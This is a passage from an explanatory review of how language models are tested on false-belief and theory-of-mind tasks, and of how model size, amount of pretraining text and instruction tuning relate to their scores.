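# How model size, instruction tuning, step-by-step prompting and reasoning training change theory-of-mind performance in language models

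## How belief reasoning is tested and scored in language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, and psychologists have since tested the ability in children, adults and several other species. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The models' scores have risen, and researchers have credited this to larger models and more training text, training on instructions and human preferences, prompts that ask for step-by-step answers, and training aimed at reasoning. They disagree about what the rise means. A model may have become better at tracking what each character in a story believes, or at using the wording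 and format of the tests, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

### The false-belief task

Much of this testing goes back to a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told to children in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out playing, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) report in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that none of the three- to four-year-olds in the original study pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

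Psychologists call this a false-belief task. It separates where an object is from where someone believes it is, which are normally the same. A child who points to the object's actual location, the green cupboard, fails. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced a version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and researchers still call such stories "Sally-Anne" stories.

Someone with no notion of belief can pass the task by following the rule "name the place where the object used to be", which also leads to the blue cupboard. Researchers therefore add a true-belief control, in which the character is present when the object moves and so knows where it is. The old-place rule gives the wrong answer there.

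### One story in sixteen versions

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) built a set of passages around this contrast in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, and several later studies reuse them. In one passage, Sean has been reading. He puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket, and then Anna comes in. In the false-belief version, Sean goes to the kitchen for something to eat, and Anna moves the book from the box to the basket while he is out. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move it before going to the kitchen. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read, and the reader or model has to supply the last word of the passage.

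| Sean's belief | Cue | What Sean sees | Last sentence | Right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Explicit | He is in the kitchen when Anna moves the book | "Sean thinks the book is in the ___" | box |
| False | Implicit | He is in the kitchen when Anna moves the book | "Sean goes to get the book from the ___" | box |
| True | Explicit | He watches Anna move the book, then goes to the kitchen | "Sean thinks the book is in the ___" | basket |
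| True | Implicit | He watches Anna move the book, then goes to the kitchen | "Sean goes to get the book from the ___" | basket |

Sean leaves the room in all four versions, and whether his belief is true depends on whether he leaves before or after the move. A model that had merely learned to link leaving with a mistaken belief would therefore get the true-belief rows wrong.

The test uses two cues because English speakers tend to say "thinks" when they doubt what the other person believes or know it to be false. If they were sure Alex was right that Bo had gone to the store, they would more naturally say that Alex *knows* it. A model could therefore take "thinks" as a hint that Sean is mistaken, whatever the rest of the passage implies. The implicit cue avoids this hint by naming only an action.

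Trott and colleagues also varied the order in which the passage mentions the two places. Sean may put the book in the box before or after he takes the sweater from the basket, and the sentence about the move may end with either place. Every passage mentions each location twice. With two belief conditions, two cues, two choices of first-mentioned place and two of last-mentioned place, each story has 16 versions, so the 12 stories make 192 passages. A model that always picks the first-mentioned place, or always picks the last-mentioned place, gets half of them right.

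Two further checks address memorisation and misreading. Trott and colleagues wrote new passages so that the test items could not have been in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. Kouwenhoven and colleagues later searched for the passages in the published training data of two families of open models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They found seven links to the battery's online archive in the index of a large web crawl, but the crawler had stored those pages without the passages. To check for misreading, Trott and colleagues asked their human participants where the object really was at the start and end of the story, and excluded anyone who got either answer wrong. GPT-3 answered both questions correctly on 86% of items, so some of its errors about belief may have come from misreading the story.

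### Why both halves of the test have to count

Suppose a model always names the object's first location, the place where it was before anyone moved it. On the 96 false-belief passages this is right every time, for a score of 100%. On the 96 true-belief passages it is wrong every time. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (false-belief accuracy + true-belief accuracy) / 2 = (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

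This score is no better than chance. Plain accuracy over all 192 passages is the same because the two halves of the battery are equal in size, but the model would have scored 100% on a test made up only of false-belief stories.

Real models come close to this extreme. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network) at the end of its initial training. It got 97.9% of the false-belief passages with "thinks" right but only 35.4% of the matching true-belief ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 67%. The 7-billion-parameter model fails in the opposite direction when the cue is an action, with 4.2% on false belief and 100% on true belief, or about 52% balanced. The false-belief scores alone would rank the first model far above the second, and the true-belief scores alone would reverse that ranking.

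Kouwenhoven and colleagues also use a score they call strict, which credits a model for a passage only if it answers correctly under both cues. This excludes successes that depend on the verb. It also lowers the chance level to a quarter, assuming the model guesses each answer independently.

### Log-odds, written answers and multiple choice

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the most direct way to score it is to read off the probabilities of the two candidate words. Trott and colleagues take the difference of their logarithms:

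log-odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location)

A positive value means that the model favours the object's original location, and a negative value means that it favours the final location. The correct sign is positive for false-belief passages and negative for true-belief passages.

Suppose that after the false-belief passage about Sean, a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. The log-odds are ln 0.30 − ln 0.10 = 1.10, which is correct because it is positive. After the true-belief passage, the model gives "box" 0.20 and "basket" 0.15, so the log-odds are ln 0.20 − ln 0.15 = 0.29, which is wrong because it should be negative. The model scores 50% on the two passages, even though its log-odds correctly fell by 0.81 when Sean saw the move.

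The example shows why papers using this method report both accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the log-odds. Sensitivity, which Trott and colleagues used for their main analysis, depends on whether the log-odds shift reliably between the belief conditions after a regression controls for the cue and the order of mention. Calling a model sensitive to false beliefs is a weaker claim than saying it answers false-belief questions correctly, because a general preference for one location can outweigh the shift and make its answers wrong.

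Models read and write tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. If "basket" is split into two fragments, the scorer adds their log probabilities. The fragment "box" might be the beginning of "boxes", so Kouwenhoven and colleagues also adjust its probability by how likely the model is to start a new word straight after it. Log-odds compare only the two candidate words, so probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same 1.10 as 0.30 and 0.10, although in the first case the model would almost never have written either word.

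The second method lets the model write its answer, which a person or a program then compares with the right one. Trott and colleagues also tried this with GPT-3, taking its most probable next word as the answer. Accuracy was 73.4%, against 74.5% by log-odds (people reached 82.7%), so the choice of method made little difference for that model and those passages. The choice matters a good deal when a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, known as chain of thought, because log-odds taken straight after "Sean thinks the book is in the" are measured before the model can write any such steps. Kouwenhoven and colleagues use log-odds for reasoning models too, so their figures for those models show how training changed the immediate continuation, without any written reasoning.

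Researchers choose the prompt format separately from the scoring method. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) present one passage about a man called David and some wine in three formats. The first is plain text that stops before the last word. The second puts the same text inside the markers that a chat model expects around a user's message. The third is a story followed by a question about where David thinks the wine is, with the start of the answer supplied. They measure the log-odds at the same final gap in all three. Comparing the results can help show whether a chat model does poorly on beliefs or only on unfinished sentences.

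The remaining method, multiple choice, lists the possible answers and asks the model to pick one. It is easy to mark, but the options can give the answer away. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a test whose correct options happen to share more words with the question than the incorrect ones. Chance also varies with the number of options, so raw scores are hard to compare across tests. A score of 50% is equal to chance when there are two options, but seven and a half times chance when there are fifteen.

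### Six other benchmarks

Later studies also rely on question sets larger than the 192 passages. These sets differ partly in the order of belief they test, which is the number of nested minds. "Ann thinks" is first order, and "Ann thinks that Bob thinks" is second order. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gives "I think you believe that she knows" as an example of a third-order statement. The table in Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is a useful guide to the formats of several of the sets below.

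ToMi, the oldest of these benchmarks, consists of short stories, written from templates, about people who move objects between containers. The questions are about first- and second-order beliefs, and the model answers in a word or a short phrase.

BigToM replaces the template with a causal scheme. A language model writes stories in which a character's observations lead to a belief, and that belief and a desire lead to an action. The model being tested then answers multiple-choice questions about one of these steps, such as what the character believes or will do next.

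Hi-ToM has the most deeply nested belief questions. *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced this set of Sally-Anne-like stories with multiple-choice questions to test third-order belief and beyond. Each story has five questions, from order 0 (where is the object?) to order 4. Each question has 15 options, so random guessing would score about 6.7%. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the characters also talk to one another and sometimes lie, publicly or privately, which makes the high-order questions even harder.

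*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests belief reasoning with conversations instead of narrated stories. In these conversations, some speakers know things that others do not. The benchmark asks about first- and second-order beliefs in several forms (open questions, multiple choice, yes or no) that all require the same reasoning, so a model that gets one form right and another wrong is not doing that reasoning reliably.

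*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of abilities than the other benchmarks, with belief as only one of them, but in less depth. Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote new multiple-choice items to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. In their own tests, now more than two years old, GPT-4 scored over 10 percentage points lower than people.

*ToMATO* (2025) also uses conversations, but the speakers are two copies of a Llama 3 chat model. They play characters with assigned personality traits and write out their private thoughts as they talk. Those thoughts supply the correct answers to four-option questions about first- and second-order mental states. This makes the answer key easy to produce at scale, but it is grounded less directly than one for a story whose facts determine what a character can know.

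### From base model to reasoning model

The claims about rising scores mostly come from comparing models at different stages of training, and these stages build on one another. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. The resulting base model continues text, and its training doesn't require it to treat a question as a request for an answer. Pretraining text often describes people who know, suspect or wrongly believe things, so reasoning about beliefs might well help the model predict the next token. The same text also includes discussions of the Maxi and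 Sally-Anne false-belief tests.

Instruction tuning, technically called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on examples of requests paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now in the kind of answer a user would want.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the model is trained to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a second network. It trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

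Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reward chains that end in the right answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The ordinary OLMo 2 chat models also go through a round of RLVR, so its use does not by itself make a model a reasoning model.

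The label "instruct" covers different training stages in different models. Among the models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, it means SFT alone in K2-V2, SFT and DPO in Llama 3, and SFT, DPO and RLVR in OLMo 2. A performance gap between a base model and its instruct version is the combined effect of all the training between them, and researchers can attribute it to one stage only when intermediate versions are published.

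### Two explanations of a rising score

A new model may beat its predecessor on false-belief questions because it is better at tracking beliefs. As it reads, it forms some record of what each character has seen and been told, and it answers from that record. It may also score higher because it is better at taking the test. For example, it may recognise a Sally-Anne story and give the usual answer, treat the word "thinks" as a cue that the belief is false, or be better at answering in the required format. Both explanations can apply to the same model, in different proportions for different items.

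Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models to whether a model is expected to match people's outputs or the computation that produces them. In people, that computation maps observed actions to mental states. They illustrate the distinction with a lookup table that returns the right product for every pair of numbers on a multiplication test. The table matches people's answers but has not learned to multiply, and adding rows to fix its failures brings it no closer to doing so. They read most of the positive findings on theory of mind as evidence of matching behaviour, and most of the negative ones as attempts to show that the computation differs, so the two sets of results need not contradict each other.

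Trott and colleagues also reject the common inference that if a model scores high, either it has theory of mind or the test never measured it in people. The mirror test checks whether an animal that sees a red dot on its reflection touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears. The robot would pass without recognising itself, and the test could still be valid for children. On this view, a test can be valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues place it between two others. Some would judge any system by its behaviour, whether it is a model or an infant, while others hold that a system without a body or a social life cannot attribute beliefs, whatever it scores. They endorse none of the three and say their data cannot decide between them.

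The two explanations for rising scores can be tested without settling how people reason about beliefs or showing that a model does it the same way. The strongest claim, according to Hu and colleagues, is that a model has a theory of how mental states cause actions and uses it to work back from actions to mental states, as some psychologists think people do. But a model that kept an accurate list of who saw what, and used it, would also be tracking beliefs, even if no human mind worked that way.

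Controls are the easiest way to test whether a model has improved at tracking beliefs. If it has, true-belief and false-belief accuracy should rise together, and changing the last sentence from Sean "thinks" to Sean "goes to get" should make little difference. If the model has only become better at recognising this type of story, false-belief accuracy can climb while true-belief accuracy stalls or falls. The two scores need not match exactly, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults also seem to find the true-belief passages somewhat harder.

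Researchers also test belief tracking by altering the stories. If a model tracks beliefs, its answers should stay the same when names, objects or phrasing change but everyone's knowledge does not, and they should reverse when a small change lets the character see the truth. A model that relies on the story's familiar form should do the opposite, and models have often failed on such altered stories. Hu and colleagues warn against treating every failure as proof that a model does not track beliefs, because an altered item may require something else as well, such as knowing that people can see into a transparent bag. Success can also mislead, because the company behind a closed model may train on published failures, and the next version may then pass those items without reasoning any differently. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing frozen models, preferably open ones.

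Researchers can also examine the internal activations of open models. If a model tracks beliefs, its activations should represent where Sean thinks the book is separately from where the book is, and this representation should stay the same across wordings and stories. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read this information from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so researchers also add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations and check whether the answer changes. If the gains come from the format, the directions that change the answer should correspond to features of the test, such as the presence of the word "thinks". Researchers must still decide beforehand what would count as a belief inside a network, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, no method of examining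 the network can settle that question.

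## Model size and the amount of pretraining

In early tests, larger models did only slightly better on questions about belief. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, gave three sizes of GPT-3 the ToMi stories, with up to 24 solved examples in the prompt. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The largest model, davinci, got at most 60% of the belief questions right, and the two smaller ones never passed 55%. Davinci answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly, so it could follow the plot. Its accuracy on true-belief questions rose with the first few solved examples and then fell. Sap and colleagues attributed the peak to the model's tendency to name the object's most recent location, which is the right answer when the character saw the move. They concluded that increasing size alone was probably not the most effective way to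 give models social intelligence.

A year later, Kosinski (2023) reported very different results in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of his 40 false-belief tasks, while the first version of davinci solved about 40%, the second 70%, the third 90%, and GPT-4 95%. He suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. Some readers took this as a finding about size. *Making sense of transformer success*, for instance, states that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters have no theory of mind, and that above that threshold it increases with size.

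Kosinski made the test much harder after criticism from reviewers. Half of the tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) involve a moved object, and half involve a misleading label. In one of the label tasks, Sam finds a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Each false-belief story comes with three true-belief controls, including one in which Sam looks inside the bag first. All four stories also appear with the contents or locations swapped, making eight stories per task. The model answers one prompt about the facts and one about the belief for each story, and it solves the task only if all 16 answers are right.

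The third davinci model solved 90% of the tasks at first, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% after he added the true-belief controls. Most of its apparent ability disappeared once it also had to recognise when a character's belief was true. GPT-4 fell much less, from 95% to 75% after both changes.

The all-or-nothing scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it may have been. A model that gets each prompt right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 0.90^16, or about 19%, of the tasks. At 98% per prompt, it would solve about 72%. These figures are close to the scores of the third davinci model and GPT-4. Errors on closely related prompts are unlikely to be independent, so the true accuracies per prompt are probably different, but a modest improvement on each prompt could produce a jump of this size.

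Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two types of task, and took this as a sign that a single ability underlies both. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because his eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would rise together across such a range. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcomed his controls but asked for more to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning.

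### Why the GPT models could not isolate size

Kosinski lists all three davinci versions at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, size cannot explain why scores on his original test rose from 40% for the May 2020 version to 90% for the November 2022 version. GPT-4 may well be larger, but he lists its size as unknown, and it also came later and was trained differently.

Even the figure of 175 billion parameters is an outside estimate. On the same estimates, the largest model that Sap and colleagues tested had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored about five percentage points higher. The davinci series gained 50 points on Kosinski's first test with no increase in parameters. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast shows that one can conclude little about the effect of size from comparing GPT models in order of release.

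To separate the effect of size from that of training, researchers need many models whose sizes and training they know. Companies usually withhold this information for closed models. Trott and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders often don't know how many parameters a model has, how many tokens it read in training, or whether and how it was instruction-tuned. Companies also withdraw old models. OpenAI has retired the one GPT-3 model used in the original 192-passage study, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly.

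### Forty-one open models

In a 2026 study, Trott and colleagues used the 192 passages to test 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Most families included both base and instruction-tuned models.

The researchers first tested which models were sensitive to the character's knowledge at all, correcting for the 41 comparisons. Fourteen models (34%) passed, and in all of them the log-odds moved in the right direction.

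On average, the models got 56.4% of the passages right, only slightly better than guessing. OLMo 2 13B (13 billion parameters) did best with 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 in the original study but below people's 82.7%.

Trott and colleagues then used a regression to predict each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, its number of training tokens and whether it was instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters had a statistically significant effect. Each tenfold increase, such as from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, was associated with an average gain of about eight percentage points, with a standard error of two points.

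The three factors together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, so individual models can differ considerably from that average. For example, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models did better than the 32-billion-parameter ones. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models through an online service, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. These scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. The best of them has more than five times as many parameters as OLMo 2 13B but scored slightly lower.

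Trott and colleagues also compared the models' log-odds with people's answers passage by passage. Larger models matched people more closely, but even the best model accounted for only 26% of the variation between passages. For every model, whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for the model's log-odds, so none of the models fully reproduced how people respond to what a character knows.

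### Gains on false belief, losses on true belief

Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked at the false-belief and true-belief halves of the test separately in 17 models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models did much better on false belief and worse on true belief, a difference that an average over all 192 passages cannot show.

The larger models do better on false beliefs than on true ones, the reverse of the pattern in young children. Adults also do better on false beliefs, but the gap is much smaller.

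The OLMo 2 family shows how this happens. The table below gives percentage accuracy at the end of the main stage of pretraining, based on figures in Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Each false-belief or true-belief accuracy is based on 48 passages.

| Model | "thinks": false belief | "thinks": true belief | "thinks": balanced | "goes to get": false belief | "goes to get": true belief | "goes to get": balanced |
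|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29.2 | 75.0 | 52.1 | 25.0 | 77.1 | 51.0 |
| 7B | 56.2 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 4.2 | 100 | 52.1 |
| 13B | 93.8 | 18.8 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 89.6 | 71.9 |
| 32B | 97.9 | 35.4 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

When the last sentence uses "thinks", false-belief accuracy rises from 29.2% to 97.9% as the models grow, but true-belief accuracy falls from 75.0% to 35.4%. Balanced accuracy rises by only about 15 points, with a dip at 13B.

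The 13B model is the clearest case. It gets 45 of the 48 false-belief passages right but only 9 of the 48 true-belief passages. So it names the book's original place 94% of the time when Sean missed the move and 81% of the time when he watched it, a difference of only 13 percentage points.

The same model does far better when the last sentence says that Sean "goes to get" the book. It then names the original place in 54% of the false-belief passages and 10% of the true-belief ones, a difference of 44 points. Balanced accuracy with this cue rises with each increase in model size, from 51.0% at 1B to 79.2% at 32B. The larger models gain many more correct answers on false-belief passages than they lose on true-belief ones, which suggests that they aren't just naming the original place more often whatever the character believes.

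These results come from four models and twelve underlying stories, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. The order of the two largest models also differs between studies. Averaged over both cues, the 32B model in the table scores 73% and the 13B model 64%, whereas Trott and colleagues found the 13B models ahead. They tested the finished releases instead of the models at the end of the main pretraining stage, and they calculated word probabilities slightly differently. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

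### The verb "thinks"

In the table, using "thinks" instead of "goes to get" improves the models' performance when the character is mistaken and worsens it when the character is right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call this pattern a crossover and find it across the model families. Their explanation starts from how people use "thinks".

Linguists call the hint of doubt in "thinks" an anti-presupposition. People can think true things, so the verb doesn't strictly imply that a belief is wrong, but in ordinary text it probably often describes false beliefs.

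A model trained to predict text could learn that association without learning how people come to hold beliefs. Suppose the model has correctly tracked the book to the basket. The words "Sean thinks the book is in the" then make it favour a different place, and the box is the only other candidate. This gives the right answer if Sean was in the kitchen during the move and the wrong one if he was watching. Sally-Anne stories in the training text may have the same effect, because most of them end with a character who is mistaken. Kouwenhoven and colleagues believe the two influences work together. They also changed the answers of one OLMo 2 model by adding or removing a "think" direction in its activations, which supports the part of the explanation about the verb.

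Trott and colleagues reexamined the answers of the 613 participants in the original study and found that people were also more likely to name the object's original place after "thinks" than after an action. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models, but the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

A model with a bias after "thinks" may still be able to reason about beliefs, since adults have the same bias and still get most of the passages right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly argue that the verb and the familiar plot may interfere with a model's real ability to reason about beliefs. The evidence against the larger models is how strongly the verb affects them compared with everything else in the passage. In the true-belief stories, changing "goes to get" to "thinks" makes OLMo 2 13B name the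 wrong place 71 percentage points more often. Changing whether Sean saw the move, while keeping "thinks", shifts its answers by only 13 points.

Trott and colleagues suggest why models might match people on one effect but fall short on the other. The hint in "thinks" comes from the word itself, so a model can learn it from the sentences in which the word appears. To work out what Sean knows, the model has to track where everyone was when the book moved, which may be harder to learn from text alone.

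The studies disagree about whether the effect of "thinks" grows with model size. Trott and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger models, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at all sizes. In the table, "thinks" raises the share of OLMo 2 answers that name the original place by an average of 3 points at 1B, 42 at 7B, 55 at 13B and 27 at 32B. The effect is smaller at 32B than at 13B partly because the larger model already names the original place in most false-belief passages without the verb. Both groups compared "thinks" only with an action. If the anti-presupposition account is right, other verbs that leave open whether a belief is true, such as "believes" or "assumes", should have similar effects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list this as a test for future work.

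### Better at telling the cases apart, or a different default

The steady rise in accuracy with "goes to get" is the best evidence in these figures that larger models track beliefs better. It may overstate the improvement, though, because accuracy depends partly on a model's general preference for one place over the other.

Suppose a small model's log-odds average −0.5 on false-belief passages and −1.5 on true-belief passages. Both values are negative, so the model names the final place in both conditions and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Now suppose a larger model has a stronger general preference for the original place, which adds 1.0 to both values. The averages become 0.5 and −0.5, so every answer is right if we ignore variation between passages. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 100%, but the difference between the conditions is still 1.0, so the two models respond equally to what Sean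 saw.

OLMo 2 7B resembles the first model in this example. With the action cue, it names the final place in nearly every passage. The 13B model names the original place more often in both conditions, so some of its gain could come from a change in which place it names by default. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much.

Sensitivity is a better measure here, because a general preference for one place does not affect it. Trott and colleagues' results suggest that sensitivity improves with size, since 14 of the 41 models in their main sample passed the check, compared with all seven of the larger models. However, the check was less strict for the larger models, because it was corrected for seven comparisons rather than 41. The researchers report only that the test statistic was above 6 for each of the seven, whereas the lowest value among the 14 that passed in the main sample was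 11.9. Some of the larger models might therefore have failed the stricter check.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that internal representations of belief are also more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models.

It is less clear how much size helps with nested beliefs. The 192 passages test only what one character believes about an object, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues name as a limitation of their results. An advantage on first-order questions may not carry over to second-order ones. A high score on a classic second-order story is not conclusive either, because Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but sometimes failed reworded or altered versions.

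### How much text a model needs

Larger models have often been trained on more text, so some of the benefit credited to size could come from the additional training. The regression on 41 models found no significant effect of the number of training tokens, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. Models in the same family tend to be trained on similar amounts of text. All the Pythia models in a later study, for example, were trained on 299 billion tokens. The estimate therefore relied largely on comparisons between families, which also differ in their data and design. The regression also estimated a single effect of tokens across all sizes, which would have made it hard to detect an effect that appears only in larger models.

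Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found such an effect in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Checkpoints of the same model have the same number of parameters but have been trained on different amounts of text. The sample included four Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and three OLMo 2 models that had been trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens by the end of the main training stage.

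Larger models were more accurate only when they had also been trained on a large amount of text. The Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also stayed at chance, even though it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, late in the main stage of pretraining.

Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B are almost the same size, but OLMo 2 13B was trained on about 17 times as much text, and only it scored above chance. More text did not make up for small size in OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on 13 times as much text as any Pythia model and showed no gain. The two families also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that the amount of text alone is responsible. The checkpoints of the 7B and 13B models are better evidence for the effect of text volume because they allow each model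 to be compared with itself at different points in training.

A model that scores at chance can still make systematic errors. Averaged over all its checkpoints, Pythia 12B got 34% of the false-belief passages right and 64% of the true-belief ones. It tended to name the object's real location, whatever the character had seen. Its errors resemble those of the young children who said Maxi would look in the green cupboard.

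Rivière and colleagues observed that, near the end of the main stage, OLMo 2 13B's accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief passages with an action cue and, at the same time, suddenly fell on true-belief passages with "thinks". In both cases, the model had begun to name the original place more often. This fits the worry about a shifted default, since part of what looks like a new ability may be a change in which place the model favours.

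Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested OLMo 2 during pretraining on the false-belief passages and on BLiMP, a benchmark that uses pairs of minimally different sentences to test 67 grammatical phenomena, and found that grammar came much earlier. According to their main text, the model passed 80% on grammar after 0.05% of its training tokens and rose above chance on false belief only after 12.5%. Their appendix gives different figures for the 7B model, which was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens. It reached the grammar threshold within 25 billion tokens (about 0.6%) and stayed above chance on false belief only after at least 300 billion (about 8%). The exact points are uncertain, but even on the appendix's figures the false-belief task took at least 12 times as much text.

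The Pythia models were also trained on almost exactly 300 billion tokens in total, so their training may have stopped at about the point where OLMo 2 7B was starting to get the task right. If so, the larger Pythia models could have improved with more text, although nobody can tell from the released checkpoints.

After that point, the 7B model's grammar scores stayed high, but its results on the false-belief task kept fluctuating, and its accuracy on the false-belief half got worse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that command of grammar may be necessary for the task, but they see no reason to expect more text alone to produce the ability to reason about beliefs. Rivière and colleagues point out that by the time any of these models rose above chance, it had already been trained on far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

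## Instruction tuning and preference tuning

A base model continues text. If its input ends with "Where will Sally look for the ball?", it might continue with the right answer or with another worksheet question. Instruction tuning and preference tuning make an answer much more likely. That alone could raise a model's score, even if the model tracks beliefs no better than before.

Tuning could also change how a model interprets a question. Training on helpful answers rewards taking into account why someone is asking and which details matter to them, much as people usually do. Tuning could also make the model more cautious, so that it replies that a story does not specify what a character knows. Or it could improve belief tracking itself, perhaps by making the model rely more on information about who saw what.

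Researchers can partly separate these possibilities. If tuning only teaches a model to answer questions, the tuned model's advantage should shrink when the test is an unfinished sentence, a format that suits a base model equally well. If tuning makes the model more cautious, scores should fall on written answers but much less under log-odds scoring, which compares only the two locations, so the model can't answer "unclear". If tuning improves belief tracking, scores should rise on false-belief passages without a matching loss on true-belief ones.

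### Eleven models and 73 schoolchildren

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared four base models and seven tuned models with children aged 7 to 10. The younger children took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, in which characters lie, joke or speak sarcastically and the reader has to explain why. The older ones judged statements about nested beliefs, such as whether Helen thought Sam doubted that she knew where a shop was. The models took all of these tests. To limit the benefit of memorised answers, the researchers also gave them two rewritten versions of the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, one with new names and objects and one with an entirely new scenario.

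Tuned models from the GPT family did better than the other models and often better than the children, while the base models mostly failed. The gap was less clear on the easiest test, the first-order Sally-Anne test, where three of the four base models and four of the seven tuned ones beat the children. On the second-order test, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the children.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication. People are understood and accepted by others when they consider what a listener knows and wants, and tuning similarly rewards a model for answers that suit the user and the context. A model that has learned to coordinate with a user's perspective might then also do better on questions about a character's perspective. The step from user to character is the weak part of this argument, because a model could learn what kind of answer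 people like without working out what a character saw.

The comparison could not show that tuning caused the difference. Hu and colleagues object that the study compared a base model with its own tuned version only in the Falcon family. Both Falcon models had 7 billion parameters and were among the weaker performers on the Sally-Anne tests. The other tuned models also differed from the base models in size or architecture, and GPT-4 was probably the largest model in the study.

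The two groups also received different prompts. The tuned models answered questions close to those the children saw, while the base models completed sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". The researchers followed the Sally-Anne question with "Why?", and each tuned model had to explain its own answer, right or wrong. The base models' output went off track so often that the researchers gave them the correct answer to explain. This help favoured the base models, so it cannot account for the tuned models' lead. But the need for it suggests that many of the base models' failures came from not producing a usable answer.

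The November 2022 version of GPT-3, a tuned model, scored low on the Sally-Anne tests even though it had solved 90% of Kosinski's original false-belief tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because they asked it open questions, whereas Kosinski had it complete sentences. They had the untuned davinci model, which they list at the same size, complete sentences, and it beat the children on the first-order test. If they are right about the cause, the format of the test can matter more than whether the model has been tuned.

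### When a cooperative reading leads to the wrong answer

Reading cooperatively could also make a model worse at these tests. People tend to mention things in conversation because they are relevant. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model tuned to be helpful may therefore give too much weight to details that a test includes only as distractions.

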